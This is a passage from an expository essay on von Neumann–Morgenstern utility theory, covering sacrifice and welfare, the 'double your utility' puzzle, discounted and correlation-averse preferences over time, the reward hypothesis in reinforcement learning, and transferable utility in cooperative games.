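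The formula √(c₁ × c₂) described her preferences only over ways of spending $100 on herself. It leaves out her brother, so it cannot be her utility function for a choice that affects him. Its fall from 50 for an even split to 0 for two days without any money is therefore not a sacrifice of utility. She sacrifices $100 and two days' meals, and probably some welfare too, if welfare depends on how her own life goes. *VNM expected utility theory* recommends keeping "welfare" as a separate word because a person can give up welfare for others, or have more of it than others do.

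Someone can act against their own preferences, at least if preferences are judgments rather than choices. A smoker who thinks it best to stop but lights another cigarette has chosen the outcome with the lower utility out of weakness of will. The woman would have made a similar mistake if she thought it best, all things considered, to keep her money but gave it away because she could not bear an awkward conversation. Few people would call that a sacrifice for her brother.

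Like the doctor who preferred the remote clinic, people can give up happiness without giving up VNM utility. In *ambiguity of utility*, the economist David Friedman (2009) thinks many people would choose to know if they had only months to live, although knowing would make those months very unpleasant, because they would want to talk to their families, finish projects, and make arrangements for the people they love.

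In a case from LessWrong in 2009, someone offers to double a person's happiness in exchange for the lives of five strangers in rural China, and then to wipe the person's memory of the deal. The person would feel no lasting guilt, so anyone who cared only about their own happiness would accept, and a refusal can't be explained as a way to get peace of mind. A person who refuses because the strangers' lives matter more to them gives up a great deal of happiness but no utility.

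Even the most generous people can maximize their own utility, because it is "their own" only in the sense that the preferences are theirs. The axioms don't restrict what an agent cares about, so they don't support the old claim that everyone is selfish at bottom. To support that claim, we would have to show that people prefer nothing but their own good.

### An offer to double your utility

A puzzle from the same LessWrong discussions treats utility as if it were a bank balance. A player may draw cards, one at a time, for as long as they like. Each card has a 90% chance of doubling the player's utility and a 10% chance of killing them. How many cards should they draw?

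Suppose the player's life now has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. Drawing a card has an expected utility of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0, or 1.8, which is more than 1, so the player should draw. The same reasoning applies after every successful draw, so they should never stop. But by the sixtieth card, they have a more than 99.8% chance of having died. Some participants concluded that maximizing expected utility might be wrong.

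Now subtract 0.9 from all of the player's utilities and make the offer again.

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | −0.9 |
| Life now | 1 | 0.1 |
| Life with "doubled" utility | 2 | 0.2 |
| Expected utility of drawing a card | 1.8 | 0.09 |

On the second scale, drawing scores 0.09 and not drawing scores 0.1, so the player should refuse. Both scales represent the same preferences before the offer, yet they seem to lead to opposite choices.

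"Double your utility" describes a different prize on each scale. A utility of 0.2 on the second scale is 1.1 on the first, a life only slightly better than the player's present one. On the first scale, a card with a 90% chance of that prize scores 0.99, so the player should refuse it there too. Doubling a bank balance gives the same amount of money whichever currency it is measured in, because an empty account is zero in every currency.

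The offer therefore needs a stipulated zero, like any claim about "twice the utility", and the obvious choice is death. If u(death) = 0, then a life X has double the utility of life now exactly when

u(life now) = ½u(X) + ½u(death).

In terms of preferences, X is so good that the player would be indifferent between carrying on as they are and tossing a coin for X or death. The card offers a 90% chance of X instead of 50%, so the description of the prize already implies that the player will accept.

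Few things we would ordinarily call a doubling would double a person's utility. *Pinpointing Utility* mentions a gamble with a 60% chance of doubling a person's remaining lifespan and a 40% chance of killing them. A person can consistently reject this gamble. If death has utility 0 and their present lifespan has utility 1, rejecting it means only that they assign the doubled lifespan a utility below 1/0.6, or 1⅔.

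The long run of cards is less paradoxical on this reading. After sixty successful draws, the player's utility would be 2⁶⁰, which is more than a billion billion. By definition, this is a life so good that they would trade their present one for less than a one-in-a-billion-billion chance of it. Sixty cards offer a chance of about one in 560. It is hard to believe that anyone has such preferences, but that is a reason to doubt that the prize exists. If the best life a player can have has a utility of 10, three doublings take them to 8, and nobody can offer them a fourth. (Whether a rational agent's utilities can rise without limit is a separate dispute.)

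One participant used this point to answer critics of expected utility. He argued that promising to double a player's VNM utility amounts to promising something good enough that the player will accept the offer. A player whose preferences satisfy the axioms therefore accepts, while one whose preferences violate them has no VNM utility to double, which makes the promise meaningless. The case cannot test whether people ought to maximize expected utility, because it assumes that the player already does.

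Another participant was not persuaded. He thought of expected utility maximization as a tool with adjustable settings: a set of probabilities and a utility function. In his view, anyone using the tool would draw the card, whatever the settings. If a person would refuse after careful reflection, no settings can match their preferences, so the tool is wrong for them.

This argument fails because "double" refers to the utility function, so changing the function also changes the prize. If we describe the prize in other terms, such as twice as many years of life, some settings of the tool no longer favor drawing the card. We can then represent a person who refuses to draw by giving the extra years a lower utility.

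The case can be turned into a real test of the axioms without the word "double". We could ask a person whether they would give up their present life for a gamble between a particular life, such as 200 healthy years among friends, and death, at various odds. Anyone who accepted a 50% chance of that life but refused a 90% chance would break the axioms, because a higher chance of the better prize is always better. A person who refused a 50% chance of every possible life, but would accept a 99% chance of some life, could satisfy all the axioms. For this person, no life is good enough to count as a doubling, so nobody could make them the original offer. Someone who refused every chance short of certainty, however good the life, would break continuity, like the person in Fishburn's example who will not risk execution for an extra dollar at any odds.

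The participant who defended expected utility agreed that the puzzle is interesting if the cards double something *other* than VNM utility. Suppose V measures how good a life is, with death at 0 and the player's present life at 1, and each successful card doubles V. The player's VNM utility might be ln(V + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm, so that further increases in V matter less and less. Drawing the first card then has an expected utility of 0.9 × ln 3, or about 0.99, and not drawing has a utility of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the player draws. After nine successful draws, V is 512. Drawing a tenth card has an expected utility of 0.9 × ln 1,025, or about 6.239, and stopping has a utility of ln 513, or about 6.240. A player who maximizes expected utility at each step therefore stops after nine cards.

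To double this player's *utility* each time, successive cards would have to raise V from 1 to 3, then to 15, 255 and 65,535.

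## When utilities can be added over time

Economists routinely write a person's lifetime utility as a sum of yearly utilities, with later years counting for less:

U = u(c₁) + ρu(c₂) + ρ²u(c₃) + …

Here c₁ is what the person consumes in the first year, c₂ in the second, and so on. The *discount factor* ρ is a number between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.9, a year with a utility of 10 adds 10 to the total if it comes first, 9 if second and 8.1 if third. This model, *discounted utility*, adds up the utilities of the years like deposits in an account. The VNM axioms also permit preferences that don't allow such a sum. The woman with $100, for example, had a utility for two days that nobody could divide between them.

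### Samuelson's formula and his doubts about it

Paul Samuelson introduced the model in 1937, treating time as continuous. His total was

∫ U(x) e^(−πt) dt,

where x is the rate at which a person spends at time t and π is the rate at which they discount the future. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, argues that Samuelson's real aim was to measure utility, and that he arrived at a theory of choice over time on the way.

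His method was to give someone a sum of money, let the unspent part earn interest at a rate r, and watch how fast they spent it. Someone who maximizes the integral spends so that the marginal utility U′(x) is proportional to e^((π − r)t). Suppose π is 5% a year and r is 3%. If U is the logarithm, spending falls by about 2% a year. If U is the square root, it falls by about 4%, because marginal utility changes less as spending changes. An observer who knows both rates can work out U from the pattern of spending, except for its zero and unit. The observer can find π because it equals the interest rate at which the person spends at a steady pace.

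Samuelson ended his paper with its "serious limitations". He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximizes an integral of this kind. The formula requires satisfaction at each moment to depend only on consumption at that moment. Fievet's counterexample is a diner who values the first course differently depending on whether there will be a second.

### Conditions on sure plans

Koopmans's *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) starts instead from preferences between *consumption programs*, which specify what a person will consume in every future period. *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) restates his two main conditions and repairs his proof.

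Under *initial-tradeoff independence*, a person's ranking of two plans for today and tomorrow does not depend on what comes afterwards, as long as it is the same for both plans. Someone who hates eating the same dinner two days running breaks this condition. If Wednesday's dinner will be fish, they would rather have fish on Monday and steak on Tuesday, but if it will be steak, they would prefer the reverse order.

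*Stationarity* requires that if two programs have the same first period, dropping that period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change their ranking. In Fievet's example, a person who is indifferent between €1,000 today and €1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between €1,000 in five years and €1,100 in six.

If a person's preferences are also complete and transitive, the first period matters to them, and their preferences meet technical conditions on continuity and the distant future, then a discounted sum ranks the programs as the person does. Its discount factor is unique, and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Koopmans had applied his conditions to every conceivable program, which unintentionally forced u to have upper and lower limits. Bleichrodt and colleagues avoid this by covering only programs whose remote future matters little. If the person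 prefers such a program to constant consumption at some level, they must still prefer it when its consumption changes permanently to that level after some late enough date.

Bleichrodt and colleagues consider stationarity the most critical condition empirically. Evidence that people violate it has led economists to develop models in which the discount rate depends on the length of the delay.

A person can satisfy all these conditions and still have a VNM utility that is not a sum. The conditions concern only programs that are certain, and any increasing function of the discounted sum ranks those in the same order as the sum itself. A VNM utility function must also rank lotteries over programs.

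### A gamble on two days

Suppose a person will consume either 100 or 16 on each of two days. Consider three possible utility functions: log c₁ + log c₂, √(c₁ × c₂) and −1/(c₁ × c₂). All three rise with the product of c₁ and c₂, so they rank every sure pair alike. Now suppose the person has to choose between two gambles:

- Gamble A gives an even chance of 100 on both days or 16 on both days.
- Gamble B gives 100 on one day and 16 on the other, with an even chance of either order.

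The table uses logarithms to base 10 and multiplies the third function by 10,000 to avoid tiny decimals.

| | log c₁ + log c₂ | √(c₁ × c₂) | −10,000/(c₁ × c₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 on both days | 4 | 100 | −1 |
| 100 on one day, 16 on the other | 3.20 | 40 | −6.25 |
| 16 on both days | 2.41 | 16 | −39.06 |
| Gamble A | 3.20 | 58 | −20.03 |
| Gamble B | 3.20 | 40 | −6.25 |

A person with the first function is indifferent between the gambles, a person with the second prefers A, and a person with the third prefers B. All three satisfy the VNM axioms. They rank all risk-free plans the same way, so we could not tell them apart by watching them save.

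Both gambles offer an even chance of 100 or 16 on each day. They differ only in how the outcomes on the two days are paired. Fishburn proved that, if consumption on one day doesn't restrict what is possible on the other, a VNM utility function is a sum of separate daily utilities exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries that offer the same chances on each day. Decision analysts call this condition *additive independence*, and a function that splits into such a sum is *additively separable*.

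The proof is short for two days. Indifference between A and B means that

u(100, 100) + u(16, 16) = u(100, 16) + u(16, 100).

If the same holds when we replace the two 100s with any amounts c₁ and c₂, we can rearrange it as

u(c₁, c₂) = u(c₁, 16) + [u(16, c₂) − u(16, 16)].

The first term depends only on the first day and the bracket only on the second, so we have a sum. This is the test we applied earlier to sunshine and sandwiches.

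Even when daily utilities can be added, no day has a definite amount of utility. The daily utility functions must share a unit, but the zero of each is arbitrary. So we can add 5 to every utility for the first day and subtract 5 from every utility for the second without changing any preference.

To get a *discounted* sum, Fishburn needs two further conditions. The first is that the person ranks lotteries over a single period's consumption the same way in every period, and the second is a form of stationarity. He writes that the reasonableness of these conditions is "of course, doubtful in most situations", and in an exercise at the end of his chapter he asks whether the reader can imagine a situation where any of them seems reasonable. Epstein (1983) likewise had to add a stationarity postulate to derive a formula for VNM utility over time.

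Fishburn's doubt seems right to me as a point about rationality. A person who prefers B may want to avoid two bad days in a row, and a person who prefers A may find that a good day is wasted if the next one is miserable, and neither is making a mistake. Additive independence is a substantive claim about what someone cares about, and it may be close enough to true for days that have little to do with each other.

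### Whether people are indifferent

Economists call a preference for B *correlation aversion*, because A groups the good results together and the bad results together, while B pairs good with bad. Detlof von Winterfeldt tested a similar preference in 1980, using goods instead of dates. One gamble gave an even chance of nothing or of both 16 gallons of petrol and 10 pounds of minced beef. The other gave an even chance of the petrol alone or the beef alone. He reported that all but two of his 18 participants were averse to this kind of risk.

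In *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (2016; final version 2018), Andersen, Harrison and colleagues measured this attitude for payments at two dates. In autumn 2009 they ran experiments with 413 people chosen to represent Denmark's adult population. Some tasks used lotteries payable the same day to measure attitudes to risk, and others used sure payments at different dates to measure patience. A third set of 40 choices resembled the choice between A and B. One option paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other, while the second paid either the large amount on both dates or the small amount on both. There were four pairs of amounts, including 3,850 and 100 kroner, and the dates were between two weeks and a year apart.

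The chances varied from 10% to 100%, and only at 50% did the two options match on each date taken singly. Andersen and colleagues therefore estimated correlation aversion from all the tasks together, using the formula

φ(D) = D^(1 − η)/(1 − η),

where D is the discounted sum of the utilities of the two payments. If η is 0, φ(D) is just D, and the person is indifferent to correlation. Their estimate was 0.32, which was significantly different from 0. To see what this means in money, take an even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both. The average total is 3,950 kroner. Someone with the estimated preferences would give up 1,522 of that for two equal, certain payments. Without correlation aversion they would give up only 910, so correlation aversion accounts for about 40% of their caution.

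The direction of the effect is better established than its size. When Andersen and colleagues replaced their formula for φ with a more flexible one, they still found correlation aversion, but the estimated discount rate fell from 11.4% a year to 1.3%.

Rohde and Yu (2022, final version 2024) avoided such formulas in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*. They offered 256 students in Rotterdam a lottery that paid €5 or €10, with equal chances, on each of two dates. In the *positive* version, the second payment equalled the first. In the *negative* version, the second payment was whichever amount the student had not received the first time. In the *independent* version, chance decided each payment separately. To find the sure amount that each student considered as good as each version of the lottery, Rohde and Yu had the students choose between the lottery and a list of sure payments that day,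 from €1 to €20. They paid every student for one randomly chosen decision.

On average, the students valued the negative version above the positive one. The gap was 5.6% of the value of the independent version when the payments came that day and in four weeks, 6.9% when they came in one and five weeks, and 8.0% when they came in one and 24 weeks. All three gaps were highly significant. But 40–43% of the students, depending on the dates, valued the independent and positive versions equally, while 31–38% valued the independent version more and 21–27% valued the positive version more.

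The independent version allows a sharper test of expected utility. It gives each of the four possible sequences of payments a 25% chance, so it is equivalent to a coin flip between the positive and negative versions. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers the negative version to the positive one must rank the independent version strictly between them. Only 32–42% of the students had the same attitude in both comparisons. Rohde and Yu conclude that most of them violated expected utility, even in a form that does not require adding the utilities of the two payments.

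Part of this result may come from rounding. The sure payments rose in steps of €1, and the average gap between the positive and negative versions was only about €1. A student whose true values rose slightly from one version to the next could easily give the same answer for two of the three. Rounding cannot explain the answers of the 48 students (19%) who were averse to correlation in one comparison and sought it in the other, though carelessness might.

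A more serious difficulty with both experiments is that they measured preferences over *payments*, while the discounted sum concerns *consumption*. A student who receives €10 today doesn't have to spend it today. Someone who can freely save and borrow cares mainly about the total, which is always €15 in the negative version and either €10 or €20 in the positive version. They could prefer the negative version out of ordinary risk aversion, even if their utility for consumption were a perfect sum. Andersen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume participants have no access to perfect capital markets. The experiments are good evidence against adding up utilities of dated payments, but weaker evidence about adding up utilities of consumption, as economists usually do in their models.

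### Separating risk from timing

In discounted expected utility, the curve u describes both a person's attitude to risk and how willing they are to let consumption vary between dates. Someone who strongly dislikes risk must therefore also strongly dislike uneven consumption over time. When economists fit the model to data in which people seem unwilling to move consumption from one year to another, it implies levels of risk aversion that Andersen and colleagues call "absurdly high".

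In 1989, Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a model with a separate setting for each attitude. It values a life one period at a time, working backwards from the end. First, the person replaces the uncertain future with m, the sure value that they find as good. Then they combine m with today's consumption c:

m = (E[Vᵃ])^(1/a)

value now = [(1 − β)cᵏ + βmᵏ]^(1/k)

V is the value of life from the next period on, E is the expected value, and β is the weight given to the future. The number a describes the person's attitude to risk, and k describes their willingness to accept uneven consumption. If a and k are equal, the model ranks lotteries just as discounted expected utility does.

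In the two-day example, suppose β is ½, a is −2, and k is so close to 0 that today and tomorrow combine as √(c × m). If this person learns the result before the first day, they choose between gambles A and B just as someone with the utility function −1/(c₁ × c₂) would.

But suppose they will consume 40 on the first day and either 100 or 16 on the second, depending on a coin toss. If they see the toss only after the first day, the gamble is worth 22.3 to them, and the two days together are worth √(40 × 22.3), or 29.9. If they see the toss before the first day, they face an even chance of √(40 × 100) or √(40 × 16), which is worth 33.2 with the same attitude to risk.

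They would therefore give something up to learn the result early, though they cannot act on it and it does not change the amounts they will consume or the chances of each. A VNM agent whose outcomes are consumption histories treats learning early and learning late as the same lottery. An Epstein–Zin agent usually does not, so it violates VNM theory unless the time of learning is part of the outcome. Rohde and Yu told half of their students the result at the end of the session and let the other half find out from their bank payments. They found little sign that the timing mattered, though the stakes were small and the delays short.

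In *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Stanca (2023) studies the broader family of models that includes Epstein and Zin's. He shows that people with such preferences can be averse to risks that persist through time, such as a permanent fall in income, and argues that this aversion drives many of the models' results about asset prices and climate policy.

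### Reward in reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most *reward*, a number it receives after each step. Engineers define the program's *return* as the sum of these rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal.

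Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which preferences make this true. The outcomes they consider are *histories*, finite sequences of observations and actions. The preferences may belong to the program or to its designer. If they satisfy the VNM axioms, there is a utility function u on histories.

We can easily turn any such function into a sum by defining the reward for each step as the increase in u that it brings. For example, suppose the function is √(c₁ × c₂), and a history that stops after one day has a utility of 0. The first day then always brings a reward of 0. Consuming 100 on the second day brings a reward of 100 if the person also consumed 100 on the first, but only 40 if they consumed 16. These rewards add up correctly, but calculating them requires knowing the whole history. Researchers usually want a *Markov* reward, which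 depends only on the latest step.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take any two histories A and B and a step t that could come before either of them. In the simplest case, with no discounting, the agent must be indifferent between two gambles:

- An even chance of t followed by A, or B alone.
- An even chance of t followed by B, or A alone.

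Each gamble gives an even chance of t, and an even chance of A or B. As with Fishburn's condition, the agent must not care which of these go together.

With discounting, the chances change. The history that begins with t gets a chance of 1/(1 + γ), and the other history gets the rest, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. Writing t·A for t followed by A, setting the two expected utilities equal and multiplying by 1 + γ gives

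u(t·A) + γu(B) = u(t·B) + γu(A),

and therefore

u(t·A) − γu(A) = u(t·B) − γu(B).

The quantity on each side is the same whichever history follows t, so it depends only on t. Bowling and colleagues call it the reward r(t). For any history h,

u(t·h) = r(t) + γu(h).

Applying this rule to each step in turn makes u a discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, if u has this form, the preferences satisfy all five axioms. A γ of 0 at some step represents the end of a game, because nothing after that step affects u.

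Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a designer wants a program to take a different action in each of two situations, and does not mind which action goes with which situation. The best action in the second situation then depends on what the program did in the first, just as the best dinner on Tuesday depended on Wednesday's. A reward that depends only on the latest step cannot express this goal. The designer can fix this by including the first action in what the program observes at the second step.

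An agent that dislikes variation in its total can also break the axiom. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent first gets 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. Suppose its designer scores each way of behaving by the average total minus three times the variance of the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1. The agent should therefore choose 0 whenever it has already received 1. An agent that maximizes an expected sum of Markov rewards never needs to consider the rewards it has already received.

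*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes from this result that a reward function can encode only goals whose parts we can always compare and trade off, because the five axioms include the VNM axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention a designer who wants an autonomous taxi to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A single reward function has to set a rate of exchange between these aims, so it can't capture the view that no saving in time could justify even the smallest extra risk to passengers.

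Reward accumulates, so a program that has received 3, 5 and 2 points has a running total of 10, while u ranks whole histories, including the steps still to come. Reward also has a less arbitrary zero than VNM utility. Once we give the empty history a utility of 0, we can choose only the unit of reward. Without discounting, the agent is indifferent between having and skipping a step with a reward of 0.

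Even so, the program cannot spend its running total. The points already received are the same whatever it does next, so they cancel out of every comparison between its options. If two programs face the same situation and the same possible rewards, the same action is best for both, even if one has collected 1,000 points and the other none. Money is different, because a gambler with $1,000 can place bets that a gambler with nothing cannot. Points would work like money only if the designer added a rule letting the program exchange them for something, and the number of points left would then be part of the situation it faces.

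## When utility can be passed between people

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which introduced VNM utility, also assumes that people can transfer utility to one another, because von Neumann and Morgenstern equate everyone's utility with freely transferable money. On that assumption, someone who pays a friend $5 gives away 5 units of utility. A few pages later, they derive utilities from choices between gambles, and people can't transfer those utilities to one another.

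Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of coalitions needed the assumption that utility can be passed between people. Von Neumann had already solved two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. To extend this to larger games, he and Morgenstern treated a coalition as one player and everyone outside it as the opponent. But a coalition of three people has three payoffs, and the plan that is best for one member may be worst for another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern rejected the slogan "the greatest good for the greatest number" because nobody can maximize two functions at once. If the payoffs are in money, the members can maximize the total and then divide it, so a larger total can be better for all of them.

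The theorem does not depend on this assumption. Its axioms concern one agent's preferences and involve neither money nor a second person. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called their attitude to utility "mainly opportunistic" because they wanted to simplify everything except the problem they were working on. Later in the book, they examined how the theory of games changes without the money assumption. Aumann and Peleg extended that work in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (1960).

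### One number for a coalition

Game theorists now state the assumption as a condition on each player's preferences. A player has *transferable utility* if the function

U(x, m) = v(x) + m

represents their preferences, where x is an outcome, v(x) is what that outcome is worth to them in money, and m is the money they receive or pay. An extra dollar then adds one unit, whatever the outcome and however much money the player already has.

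Suppose Ann and Ben jointly own a theatre ticket worth $15 to Ann and $10 to Ben. If Ann takes the ticket and pays Ben p dollars, she gains 15 − p and he gains p, so together they gain 15 at any price. If Ben takes the ticket, they gain only 10, and both would do better if he then sold it to Ann for $12. The coalition of Ann and Ben is therefore worth 15, and by changing p they can divide the 15 however they like.

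An arrangement is *Pareto optimal* if no other arrangement would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, prove that if every member of a coalition has transferable utility, an arrangement is Pareto optimal exactly when it maximizes the sum of the members' v(x). They warn against reading this as a comparison between people. The 15 is in dollars, and Ann may be willing to pay more only because she is richer, so the calculation does not imply that she would enjoy the play more. When she pays Ben $7, his number rises by as much as hers falls, but only money passes between them.

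The players must also be free to pay one another. Kaneko and Wooders treat this as a separate assumption, about the rules of the game rather than the players' preferences, and show its effect with an example in which three players choose between plans x and y by majority vote. Plan x is worth $10 each to players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3, while plan y is worth $15 to player 3 and nothing to the others. If the players cannot pay one another, players 1 and 2 vote for x, and x wins.

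If the players can pay each other, player 3 might offer player 1 $12 to vote for y, keeping $3 and leaving player 2 with nothing. Player 2 can win player 1 back by returning to x and paying player 1 $3, which leaves player 1 with $13 and player 2 with $7. Player 3 can then offer player 2 $8. Whatever the division, some pair can do better by making a different deal. Players 1 and 2 can secure $20 together, and either of them can secure $15 with player 3. Giving every pair as much as it could secure would take $25, but there is never more than $20 to divide.

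A theorist who recommends a division may end up comparing people again. A coalition's shortfall is what it could have secured minus what its members receive, and one proposal, the *nucleolus*, starts by making the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the vote, it gives players 1 and 2 $8.33 each and player 3 $3.33, so that every pair falls short by $3.33. Kaneko and Wooders object that this treats a dollar's shortfall as equally serious for different groups, an assumption that was not needed to define a coalition's worth. They find the *Shapley value* less problematic. It pays each player the average of what they add when the players join in random order, which here is $7.50, $7.50 and $5. A player who cares only about average winnings could regard that as the expected payoff from joining at random.

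### When the rate is not constant

Now suppose that A's VNM utility for money is √m and B's is m. A has $9 and B has nothing.

| A's money | B's money | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | $0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| $4 | $5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| $1 | $8 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| $0 | $9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The first $5 that A gives B lowers A's utility by 1 unit and raises B's by 5. The next $3 also lowers A's utility by 1 unit but raises B's by only 3. Changing the units does not make the two rates equal. If we double all of A's utilities, each payment lowers A's utility by 2 units, and the first still raises B's by more than the second. A therefore cannot pass utility to B at a constant rate.

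This pair also has no single worth to divide, because the sum of their utilities depends on how they split their $9. To describe what they can achieve, we have to list the possible pairs of utilities, such as (3, 0) and (2, 5). Game theorists call this a game without side payments, though Kaneko and Wooders find the name misleading because the players may be free to pay each other.

The trouble comes entirely from risk. If A never faced a gamble, we could represent A's preferences by m as well as by √m, because both rank larger sums above smaller ones. Kaneko and Wooders list four conditions under which v(x) + m represents someone's preferences over sure outcomes:

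- The person's ranking of combinations of an outcome and a sum of money is complete and transitive.
- The person always prefers more money to less.
- Some amount of money makes up for any difference between outcomes.
- If the person is indifferent between two combinations, adding the same sum to both leaves the person indifferent.

The last condition is the most demanding. If Ann is indifferent between having the ticket plus $100 and having $115 without it, she must also be indifferent between having the ticket plus $1,000,100 and having $1,000,115 without it. Many people violate this condition because they would pay more for a ticket if they were richer. For someone who satisfies all four conditions, we can find v(x) by choosing a baseline outcome and asking how much money added to it would make it as good as x.

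When there is risk, the person must also satisfy the VNM axioms. Together with the conditions above, these imply that the person's VNM utility is φ(v(x) + m), where the increasing function φ describes their attitude to risk. For A, whose only outcomes are money, φ is the square root. Kaneko and Wooders make φ a straight line by adding *risk neutrality*, which requires that, with the outcome held fixed, the person is indifferent between an even chance of two sums of money and their average. A is not risk neutral, since an even chance of $9 or $1 has a utility of 2, the same as $4 for certain, while the average is $5. Fishburn's contractor, who is also risk averse, isn't either.

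Aumann (1960), in *Linearity of unrestrictedly transferable utilities*, proved that with three or more players, assuming unrestricted transfers of utility is equivalent to assuming that every player's utility is linear in money. This equivalence doesn't hold for two players, because two curved utilities can match if one mirrors the other. Suppose A and B always have $9 between them, and that holding $m gives A a utility of √m and B a utility of 3 − √(9 − m). Their utilities then sum to 3 however they split the money, so B gains exactly what A loses. If A also pays a third person, A and B no longer have $9 between them and the match fails.

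Kaneko and Wooders defend risk neutrality for games that people play repeatedly for sums small compared with their incomes. A player who can borrow after a loss and save after a win can keep their spending steady, so only the average result matters much to them. The defence fails if a solution requires many people to hand most of what they have to a few.

### Measuring, comparing and transferring

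Even if a good passes between people at a constant rate, we may be unable to compare how much it benefits each of them. Shubik distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Utility is *measurable* if it has an interval scale, *comparable* if the zeros and units of different people's scales are fixed relative to one another, and *transferable* if some good can serve as a means of payment at a constant rate for everyone.

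In one of his examples, two people's utilities for amounts x₁ and x₂ of two goods are

U₁ = x₁² + 2x₂ and U₂ = x₁⁴ + 3x₂.

The second good works as money. If the first person hands over four units of it, their utility falls four times as much as if they handed over one, and the second person's utility rises four times as much. This is true whatever units we choose for the two utility functions. But we cannot say whether the second person gains more utility than the first loses, because multiplying either function by 100 would not change anyone's preferences.

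For the same reason, "the greatest total utility" is undefined. Suppose these two people have two units of each good to share. With the functions as written, the sum is largest, at 22, when the second person gets everything. If we multiply the first person's utilities by 100, the sum is largest when the first person gets everything. A planner who wanted to maximize the total would have to choose the units first, and could get either result.

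Suppose we can compare the two scales and find that the first person's utilities should count double. A unit of the second good is then worth 4 to the first person and 3 to the second. If the first person gives that unit to the second, the first loses 4 units of utility and the second gains 3. By contrast, when someone pays $4, the recipient normally gets $4. Shubik calls a good "completely ideal money" only if every unit of it is worth the same to everyone.

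People's utilities can also be comparable without being transferable. Suppose two people inherit a painting that they may not sell. On a scale they both accept, it is worth 100 to one and 80 to the other, but almost nothing to either if cut in half. Neither is rich enough to buy the other out, and they live too far apart to take turns. They can still draw lots. If the one who values it more gets a 4/9 chance, each has an expected gain of 400/9, or about 44. If both had plenty of a suitable money, that person could keep the painting and pay the other 50, leaving both better off than the draw.

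Shubik concludes that utilities must be measured before they can be compared, but that a good can be transferable even if utility can be neither measured nor compared. He adds that most economists doubt comparisons of utility between people, although politicians have to make them every day when they tax one person to pay another.

### Putting people on one scale

VNM utility is measurable in Shubik's sense, but the theorem gives no common unit, because we choose the zero and unit separately for each person. Suppose a plan raises Ann's utility by 0.3 and lowers Ben's by 0.2. The sum of their utilities rises by 0.1, but it falls by 0.1 if we double all of Ben's utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern said they had found no basis for comparing the utilities of different people.

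We can stipulate a common scale, for example by giving everyone a utility of 0 for having nothing and 1 for having a dollar. *VNM expected utility theory*, a 2010 LessWrong post by Academian, favors rescaling each person's utilities to have the same mean and the same *variance*, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their mean. In the post's example, a group chooses whatever has the highest total utility. Without rescaling, a member could win every time by announcing enormous numbers.

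Suppose three members have to choose a charity. Each member's utilities below are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| | Food bank | Theatre | Animal shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, as stated | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C, as stated (each) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total, as stated | 300 | 4 | 2 |
| A, rescaled | 1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| B and C, rescaled (each) | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Total, rescaled | −1.04 | 1.74 | −0.71 |

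With the stated numbers, A gets the food bank. After rescaling, B and C get the theatre.

Academian argues that this procedure shares out power over the decision, not welfare. The group could use it to decide how much holiday each member gets, which affects their own welfare, or to choose a charity, which may affect only strangers. In both cases, rescaling limits how far one member can dominate. It cannot also measure how much the members gain, since they may gain nothing from the choice of charity. In the table, A's rescaled numbers would be the same whether A depended on the food bank for meals or had only a faint preference for it and no interest in the alternatives.

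Even as a way of sharing power, the method depends on which options we include. Suppose we add the option of throwing the money away, which A rates at 0 and B and C rate at −100. Nobody prefers this to any of the charities, but it widens B's and C's scales so much that rescaling almost eliminates the gap between their ratings of the theatre and the food bank. The food bank now wins by 2.84 to 0.62, so whoever draws up the list of options also has some power.

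Academian also concedes that rescaling does not guarantee fairness in a single decision. The post quotes Stuart Armstrong's example of two projects. The first gives one unit of utility to everyone on Earth. The second gives slightly over twelve billion units to one person chosen at random and takes one unit from everyone else. Given the world's population at the time, the two totals were about equal. Over trillions of such projects the choice would hardly matter, but with only one, most people would be worse off under the second. Academian calls the second project an unfair distribution of power and suggests that a person may simply assign it a low utility themselves.

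Comparing people's *welfare* requires a different kind of evidence. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends such comparisons with an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed measuring happiness in the smallest increments a person can notice. This would give a unit that does not come from gambles, provided that one person's smallest noticeable increment matters as much as another's.

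### Harsanyi's theorem

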